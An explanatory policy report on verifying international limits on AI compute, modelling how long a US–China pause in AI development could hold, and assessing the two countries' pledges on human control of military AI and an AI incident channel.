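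The importance of a small hidden share of compute depends on the agreement. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's compute, the total in the story is about 280 million, and a missing half a percent would be 1.4 million. A single building with 1,400 of the missing chips could reach the November draft's upper limit in about eight days at full speed. Nobody else would be allowed to train anything as large, so the cheater would soon lead the world. Under Plan A, a project using the same hidden chips would compete with monitored projects that have far more compute and keep improving. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a state hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A can therefore tolerate a less accurate count than the draft can, but it does so by letting everyone build more powerful systems.

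Large sites are easy to find. With its share of servers and cooling, an H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, along with substations and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of xAI's Colossus in Memphis and Khazna's site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. The analysts already knew about both sites. A building with 1,400 chips would need only about 2 megawatts, as an ordinary factory might, and could be anywhere. To find it, a state would probably depend on electricity records, informers, intercepted messages and the right to inspect a suspicious building at short notice.

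### Checking what declared chips are used for

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training from inference. For now, this would mean posting people inside data centres, as the November draft initially provides. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on training and use in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten, the necessary devices would take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that each new data centre would cost between 0.1% and 1% more.

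One way to limit secret training is to restrict communication between machines, which training needs much more of than inference does. When many racks of servers train one model together, they must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. In inference, they mainly receive questions and send back answers. Inspectors could remove the fast cables between racks and limit each rack to, say, 10 megabytes a second. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would then take 28 hours to send. But developers are learning to train with less communication. If they could compress the update a hundredfold, sending it would take 17 minutes, so a limit like this slows secret training but doesn't rule it out.

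Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves each rack, pick computations at random and rerun them. If a rack is only doing inference with an approved model, the rerun should produce the same answers. The samples can be small. If inspectors rerun one computation in 10,000, they have a 63% chance of catching a state that runs 10,000 forbidden ones and a 99% chance if it runs 50,000. This method requires software that gives exactly the same output each time and an agreed way to decide whether the program being rerun is itself a form of training.

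Even perfect checks of this kind would miss some uses. A state could ask its approved models to write training material for a small hidden cluster, and each answer would look like ordinary work. It could also use the models to design better algorithms.

### Checking algorithms and people

Better algorithms weaken any limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 81 times as much computation at the start. To hold capability constant, the members would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to a fifth of one, and some home computers would need a licence.

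The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for experts who disappear from public view. Inspectors might also notice an unfamiliar technique in an approved training run. These methods are available now but unreliable, because an idea leaves no trace until somebody uses it, and a small team could test it on hardware below the limit. More years of engineering would not make them much more reliable.

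Plan A would make almost all AI research public. Rival laboratories could then check each other's training methods, and a state would gain less by stealing them. The plan would also rely mainly on larger data centres for progress, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot withdraw an algorithm once it is known. However, people working on a covert project could also read the published research.

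### Hardware that prevents violations

The checks described so far detect a violation after it has started. A hardware-enabled guarantee is a mechanism in a chip or its casing that prevents the chip from being used to break the rule. For example, a chip could count its own operations and shut down after 10²¹ unless it receives a new licence signed by both governments. An H100 at full speed would need a new licence about every 12 days. If the mechanism worked, neither government would have to detect a breach in time or credibly threaten to punish it.

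Most chips now in use were not built to support remote checks or locks. Scher and colleagues describe remote checks as early-stage and point out that an owner could refuse to install the necessary update. A state also holds its own chips for years and can take some apart to look for a way around a lock. Engineers would need to design tamper-resistant chips, both sides would need to examine the designs, and the new chips would then have to replace the old ones.

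Licences would also create a risk of wrongful refusals. Suppose that each government has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing to sign at each renewal, because of a false alarm or a bureaucratic mistake. With 31 renewals a year and two governments signing, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a year is about 46%. Each refusal would shut down the other side's data centres, including those that serve banks and hospitals, and would give that side a reason to refuse in return. Longer licences would reduce this danger, but would let a cheating government keep using its chips for longer before they stopped.

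Plan A goes further in preparing for the agreement's collapse. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each side would either hold a kill switch for the data centres the other had built since the agreement, or build its own new data centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. In the story, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. Hamamoto explains that if the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them to prevent the United States from taking them. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

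They need something like it because ending the agreement would otherwise be very dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a race that resumed after years of building up compute would be much faster than the original one. This extra danger matters little to someone who thinks the original race would almost certainly have ended in disaster. But if the risk of extinction was only 10% and AI would have improved gradually, the paper argues, a failed agreement could leave everyone much worse off than no agreement.

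In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that exposed data centres would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive a first strike, but these data centres would be valuable and easy to destroy. In a crisis, each side would be tempted to act first, perhaps because of a false alarm. He prefers smaller reciprocal steps such as notifications, crisis hotlines and agreed access to civilian clusters.

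### Who gives up what

Even with perfect verification, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an equal sacrifice. Suppose state A has 10 units of compute and state B has 2, and that without an agreement they would have 20 and 6 next year.

| Rule | Compute allowed next year (A, B) | Given up from today's stock (A, B) | Given up compared with next year (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 4 | 4, 4 | 6, 0 | 16, 2 |
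| Equal cut of 50% | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 15, 5 |
| Freeze | 10, 2 | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |

The ceiling is the same for both, but A has to shut down more than half of its chips while B can double its stock. B would like this rule, and A would probably refuse it unless it got something in return.

The percentage cut leaves A five times as large as B and reduces B to a single unit, which might be too little to support a serious AI industry. The cut looks fairer, and A gives up five times as much as B today, but compared with what each would otherwise have next year, B loses 83% of its compute and A loses 75%.

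A freeze takes nothing away from either side today, so it is the easiest rule to accept at short notice. But B would lose its chance to catch up. It had expected to go from a fifth of A's compute to three-tenths, and would instead stay at a fifth while the freeze lasted. A would forgo 10 units and B only 4, but B would forgo two-thirds of its expected compute and A only half. Each side could therefore correctly claim to be giving up more, which is the "biased equivalence" that Keohane described.

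The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for limiting AI computing power to below existing levels, set unequal ceilings that roughly followed the strength of each fleet. Britain and the United States could each keep five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's. Japan accepted the lower limit, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

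Neither AI proposal uses any of these three rules for total compute. The November draft limits the size of each training run. In the example, A and B could each train models up to the same size, but A could train more of them and would have five times as much compute to run them. A would lose its lead in capability but keep its commercial advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American technological lead. Plan A's common ceiling on capability has a similar effect, and Astral Codex Ten expects China to find an enforced tie attractive because China is now behind. The leader would accept a tie only if it feared the race more than it valued winning. B might also compensate A with something other than compute, such as wider access for inspectors or a secure supply of minerals.

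### How much transparency a state can afford

Wider access could endanger the state that grants it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Where no level of monitoring does both, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspections that could have shown that Iraq had no banned weapons would also have revealed to its enemies a great deal about how the regime protected itself.

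Limits on compute can require states to reveal sensitive information. An adversary could use a register of data centres to choose targets. To approve a training run under the November draft, a state must show inspectors all of its training code and data, which may include trade secrets, classified files and personal records. The draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices and requires a log of what they view, but they can still remember what they read. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their proposal.

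Limiting how fast a verification machine can send out data protects model weights better than it protects training methods. At one kilobit a second, stealing a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years, but stealing a training method that fits on one page of text would take less than half a minute.

Cryptography can let inspectors check computations without reading them. A state could hand over digital fingerprints of its models and records, which are short codes that change if anything in the original changes. It would then rerun, on its own machines, the samples that inspectors choose, and inspectors would compare the fingerprints. To rule out training without seeing the program, they could require that each answer follow from a small input and a small amount of computation. An ordinary reply to a user passes this test, but a training run should fail it because each step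 depends on an enormous set of parameters that earlier steps have changed. Researchers proposed this only recently and are still looking for ways around it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a state prove mathematically that an approved program produced a given answer without revealing the model or the user's question. Generating the proof takes vastly more computation than producing the answer. Checking only a tiny random sample of answers would reduce the computation, but experts disagree about whether the reduction would be enough.

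These techniques protect what is on the chips but do not hide where the chips are. For a state that fears an attack on its data centres, their location may be the more important secret, and Plan A deliberately makes data centres built after the agreement easy to destroy. The techniques also work only if each side trusts the equipment. China would suspect that an American device was being used to spy, and the United States would suspect that a Chinese device would fail to report violations.

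Both governments would therefore want to help design and test the devices. This work would take time whether or not they ever signed a limit. The Institute for Progress recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Sharing that work would reveal much less than an inspection would, and either side could stop without losing much.

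## How long a matched pause in AI development could hold

A pause protects a state only if that state discovers a rival's secret work early enough to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how early that is for two countries that have both stopped making their AI more capable. He finds that the time left for a response shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats. In his main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, while Plan A calls for a pause of about five years.

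### How a pause shortens the response window

In the model, one country leads and another is six months behind. The pause begins when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both countries then stop work on more capable models but continue their safety research. They also keep installing chips, so their compute doubles every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through both its own research and diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. The follower can copy the leader's methods, for example, or train its models on the output of the leader's models. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower has less left to copy.

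A simpler version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows why a six-month lead can take twelve months to close. If the gap is 100 points, a follower keeping pace six months behind was advancing 100 points every six months before the pause, or 16.7 a month, with 13.3 coming from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Once the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes. The follower gains only about 10 points a month when 50 remain, and 3.4 a month near the end.

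The six- and twelve-month figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project drew up in about a week in the summer of 2026. The group put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, so Gan's full model uses the share that these two estimates imply, which is 81% at the start.

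After two years of pause, both countries have 16 times as much compute as at the start. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would run four times as fast. Extra chips do not speed up diffusion, so the catch-up time falls less steeply, from 12 months initially to 8.61 at month 12 and 5.74 at month 24. Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see the same gap throughout the pause.

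The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own development, which Gan sets at zero in the main example. If inspectors always found a secret programme within ten months, they would catch a breakout that began on the first day in time, but they would be more than a month late for one that began a year into the pause.

### What each country stands to gain or lose

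Gan gives the two countries the same payoffs. Each values its survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4, and expects half that control unless one side breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
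|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

With monitoring, a country that finds its rival's programme in time can restart its own, which turns the breakout into a race. The threat to restart is credible because the race is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting only 0.6. Restarting recovers half of strategic control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40% chance of catastrophe, but reduces the country's payoff by 0.6 for extra development and 0.2 for extra risk to survival. The country is still much worse off than it was under the agreement.

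### How much monitoring the agreement needs

The owner of a secret programme gains 0.7 if nobody discovers it in time (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if somebody does (1.0 instead of 2.5). The programme stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance that none arrives during a response window of t months is e^(−mt), which must be no more than 68%. The first condition is therefore

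m × t ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

At the start of the pause, when t is 12 months, monitoring deters a breakout if m is at least 0.0319. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

The second condition concerns cost. Each country pays 27m for monitoring, and will sign only if what remains is at least as good as a race:

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, so m ≤ 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

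| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to a finding, at the rate needed to deter (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth. At month 24, each country would pay 1.8 for monitoring to secure a gain of 1.5.

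Meeting both conditions makes an agreement possible but not certain. If each country expects the other to cheat, each still does better by racing, just as two tit-for-tat players can remain stuck in mutual defection.

Longer pauses greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe in Gan's simulations. When both countries race, the risk is 80%. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both countries do. But the leader cannot pause alone for longer than 12 months without being overtaken. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3%.

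These figures assume that the first country to develop AI better than any human scientist also ends the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. If the second country's AI instead stays dangerous until it reaches the same level, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

### Why later retaliation cannot repair a breakout

In the repeated game described earlier, retaliation deterred cheating because the two players expected to meet again. In Gan's model, a successful breakout ends the game. The country that waited is left with a payoff of 0.6 and cannot retaliate later, so greater patience on either side would not help. It can respond usefully only between the start of the secret programme and the end of the window.

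If monitoring is just frequent enough to deter a breakout, a country that tried one anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement relies on both governments being unwilling to take that risk, and it gives little protection against one that misjudges the odds or values winning more than its rival assumed.

More monitoring would reduce the 68%, but the two countries won't pay for much more. If they spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would still succeed 51% of the time. That chance would fall to 10% only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

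In a simpler model, an agreement can also hold when the first party to cheat would probably win. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on chips that enforce agreed rules, set the value of an agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56%, barely above the 50% chance of winning that they expect the first to cheat to have when detection is fast.

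Aarne and Petrie's limit does not change with time. But if growing compute lets a party that cheats get further before anyone can respond, its chance of winning would rise towards the limit as the pause continued.

### What moves the date

The table shows how the result changes when Gan varies one condition at a time.

| Condition | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
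|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold for as long as the model applies, which is until month 31.8. A secret programme started after that could not catch up before the end of the 36-month pause that Gan assumes. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would hold only if the follower needed almost 14 months to catch up. It needs only 12 even on the first day, so the agreement would fail from the start.

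How quickly a government can restart development matters nearly as much as inspection, though it gets less attention. A government that needs two months to confirm a finding, consult its allies and get its laboratories working again shortens the agreement by eight months. It could avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance who can order a restart.

Compute may grow more slowly than Gan assumes, which would make the window shrink more slowly. Gan's doubling every six months is a fourfold increase each year, whereas Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and predicts that larger data centres will take longer to build. A pause might also slow growth, since companies that cannot train new models have less reason to buy chips, though they could still earn money by running existing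 ones.

If the two countries also agreed to stop adding chips, a secret programme that started in month 24 would have no more compute than one that started on the first day, so growth in compute would no longer shrink the window. But a freeze on chips has the drawbacks described earlier, especially for the follower.

### When the two countries are nearly equal

The main example gives the leader a comfortable margin because the follower depends heavily on diffusion. A follower with more compute of its own can keep progressing when there is little left to copy. If diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, with the six-month lag unchanged, its catch-up time at the start is only 9.1 months, and the agreement can hold until month 8. At 41%, the agreement can hold until month 2.5.

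A follower with as much compute as the leader and no help from diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that much. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula. At the original cost, an agreement would be possible only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead of such a follower, or 7.3 months ahead of one with half the leader's compute.

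These results complicate bargains that combine restraint with trade. The leader might offer chips to get the follower to accept a pause, but if the follower keeps those chips, it can catch up faster whenever it decides to cheat. Export controls and better protection against theft have the opposite effect. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The follower could reasonably see such measures as a way to keep it behind, and may demand an end to them as a condition of signing.

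If the two countries are equal in capability as well as compute, any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead. If a slight lead is enough to win, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. An agreement is possible only if the cheat needs a substantial lead to win. Gan measures this lead in months of progress at full speed. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement can never hold. If the cheat needs nine months, the agreement can hold until month 5.7, and if it needs twelve, until month 12.4.

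How long a pause can hold also depends on what the countries expect from a race. Gan assumes that each country would get half of the control. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from the agreement and more reason to break out, and the last month the pause can hold falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9. So if a leader boasts about how easily it would win a race and its rival believes it, the pause becomes harder to sustain.

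### Safety research as a term of the agreement

In the main example, both countries continue safety research during the pause, but the follower learns only half as much from its own. Gan considers an agreement that also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research. Inspectors would check that it does, and the commitment would last only while both countries comply. This makes safety research part of a specific exchange, in which each country does an agreed amount because the other does.

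Matching reduces the simulated risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk that the two governments expect under the agreement, lowering it to 6.8%. This raises the agreement's value to each country from 2.5 to 2.6.

This small increase makes a breakout less of an improvement over compliance, so less monitoring is needed to deter it. It also gives each country more to protect, so each is willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add some cost, but the change still extends the agreement if the cost of monitoring rises by less than 27%.

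It may be hard to tell whether a country is keeping this promise. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, which regulators would struggle to separate. It proposes that companies publish the code and results of all work done with the compute set aside for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then share the improvements with its competitors. The share set aside would start at about 5% of a company's compute and rise to 25% if the arrangement worked. The group concedes that companies might keep their best methods out of research they had to publish, which could make that research less useful.

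Gan assumes that safety research never makes models more capable, but in the AI Futures Project's modelling, spending 25% of compute on safety advances capability as much as spending another 5% on capability research. If this is roughly right, two countries could comply fully with the safety term and still advance the frontier during the pause. They could limit the problem by agreeing not to use certain results in new models, but inspectors would then have to check that as well.

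### When the danger is much greater or smaller

Gan's payoffs are based on a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, half the 80% in his simulated scenario. When he uses the scenario's risks, the agreement cannot hold at the start. The chance of surviving a race is then only 20%, so the control the leader could recover by restarting is worth 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 it would spend on development. The leader would rather wait and hope the follower's programme goes well. The follower knows this, so monitoring cannot deter it from breaking the pause, however good the inspectors are.

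Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. After 6.1 months, a race is survivable enough that the threat to restart becomes credible, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4 at the baseline monitoring cost. For the first six months, the two countries would need some other deterrent, such as sanctions or Plan A's exposed data centres. The 2025 draft treaty has a similar problem.

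A lower risk does not help much either. If development at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but there is less to gain from avoiding a race. The agreement can hold only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Some philosophers doubt that a breakout would be tempting. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build AI as capable as people in every field is in no country's interest, because it increases several kinds of catastrophic risk and the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Gan's calculation assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe, but if the country attempting a breakout expects more than a 34% chance, even a successful breakout is worth less to it than the agreement. If both governments expected a risk that high, neither would need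 deterring. Persuading the other government that a secret programme is dangerous could therefore help sustain a pause as much as adding another team of inspectors, though a government that already distrusts its rival may suspect the warning is a trick.

### How far to trust the dates

The shrinking window is a more dependable result than any of the dates, because it appears in almost every variation Gan tries. Doubling the assumed time AI takes to progress from automating engineering to surpassing all human scientists moves the agreement's last month only from 18.9 to 19.1. The payoffs affect the dates much more, but Gan says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. If both countries valued control at 5 instead of 4, the critical window would rise to about 8 months and the agreement could hold only until about month 14.

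The model also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the leader's frozen level. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day and escapes detection still does not reach the final level first. The leader restarts when the 36-month pause ends and gets there at month 39.6, because its research is more than seven times as fast as the follower's at the same level of capability. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for example in a military confrontation. Otherwise, the leader could safely respond much later than under the model's assumption.

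Gan derives the follower's catch-up time from the model but assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. The leader's compute also grows during the pause. If its breakout becomes decisive after as much progress as it would make in the first 12 months at full speed, the agreement can hold only until month 12.4. If the leader has to reach the final level to win, the agreement can still hold until month 18.9.

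A secret programme might also be smaller than the one in the model, which assumes that the follower resumes all of its normal research unnoticed. But even that programme would not need many chips, because the follower's research achieves only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced are untraceable, and that hiding even 100,000 in one place would be difficult. If the leader owned half of all the chips, 1.7% of its share would be about 170,000. Hiding that many would be hard, but inspectors could not rule it out.

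Gan's model doesn't include false findings of violations. With a 1% chance of a false finding each month, the probability of at least one in 19 months would be 17%, and each could lead a compliant country's rival to restart development. The only drawback of monitoring in the model is the resources it uses, so the model leaves out Coe and Vaynman's concern that inspections reveal military secrets.

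The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and states that he checked the output himself. He solves only one review period at a time. Each government decides once whether to pause or advance, and one that starts a secret programme cannot abandon it. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since both sides would have future benefits to protect. Renewals could also make it harder if both governments can work out roughly when the agreement will fail. Each would then have a reason to cheat shortly before that date, as players in a repeated game do when they know which round is the last.

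## The US–China pledges on military AI and the channel for AI incidents

The official agreements between the United States and China on the dangers of AI are two understandings about human control of weapons, a dialogue, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two countries reached all of these between November 2024 and November 2026, and none includes verification. They have not begun to negotiate a pause in AI development or a limit on compute.

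### The Geneva talks and the Lima statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the first official talks on AI when they met in California in 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Chinese state radio, as summarised in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, described the exchange as professional and constructive, but also mentioned Beijing's objection to American restrictions on its AI industry.

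Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, put more weight on who attended the talks. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. A different delegation would fix that mismatch but not the suspicion Sullivan describes. China may also have noticed that the Americans wanted the talks more than it did. If so, it could ask for something in return for discussing safety, and relief from export controls was an obvious choice.

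In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to a White House statement reported in Pravda's Slovak article *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, they also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested.

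That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

### The September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. The Americans kept chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and by 26 September both governments had published the results. The table compares the two governments' versions, using the wording in The Straits Times' *What to expect from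 US-China AI safety talks* and Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| | Chinese Foreign Ministry | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" |
| Talks | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
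| Next meeting | In November | By November |

The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump told reporters that he prefers the term because "artificial means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The new term is probably harmless as long as both governments use it to mean all advanced AI. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which do not yet exist, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an awkward incident could claim the channel did not cover it.

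Neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Less than a week later, people familiar with the discussions said the incident channel was still not operating. According to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*, they said the two sides had so far relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials,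 but did not explain the delay.

There is no public evidence that the dialogue met in November. In early December, the South China Morning Post said the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to the summary in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Officials may have met in private, but neither government has announced a result.

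Other bodies that the two governments had agreed on did start work. Defence officials held the first meeting of a crisis-communication group on 2–3 November, and the Board of Trade, which oversees tariff cuts, met by video on 13 November. A general breakdown in relations therefore does not explain the AI channel's delay. The American chip rule of 16 November does not explain it either, because the channel was already late when the rule came out.

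Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in two ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

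China's version was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the official news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's proposal and did not mention military operations. Trump had said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what these would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

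The two presidents also signed nothing on the subject that day, although they had an opportunity. Before the summit, Chinese, Russian and American officials had discussed the role of AI in nuclear command and control, according to South China Morning Post sources cited in Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*. But the three presidents' joint statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. It reaffirms that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

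### Equal promises that neither side can check

The Lima statement is an equal exchange on paper because both presidents affirmed the same sentence. They did not have to compare missiles with warheads or chips with gallium. However, one country may have given up more than the other, since only a country that was considering automation lost an option. Neither country can tell whether the other was considering automation or already planned to keep humans in charge.

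Breaches would be very hard to detect. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show whether an officer or a program would decide to launch. That depends on software, procedures and training that each country guards more closely than almost anything else. Inspectors who learned enough to confirm human control would also learn how to disrupt it, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control generally.

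Even a complete record of a decision might not settle the matter, because a commander is "involved" whether they have ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by software or spend an hour checking it. The Shenzhen understanding is especially vague on this point. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

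Neither government can reliably see a breach by the other, so these pledges have equivalence but almost no contingency, and in practice they are not specific reciprocity. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly argue that in Lima neither government made its policy conditional on the other's, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce what each already thought wise.

This may be enough for nuclear weapons. If the United States learned that China had let software make launch decisions, it would gain little by doing the same, since it would add the risk of an American malfunction to the risk of a Chinese one. A government that understands this will keep the promise even if its rival breaks it.

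In conventional war, by contrast, a force that lets software choose and attack targets can act faster than one that waits for human approval, so each side is tempted to cheat. If either suspects the other of cheating, it also has a reason to do the same. The Shenzhen understanding thus calls for each side to give up more military advantage than the Lima pledge does, but it defines the restraint less precisely and provides no better way to verify it.

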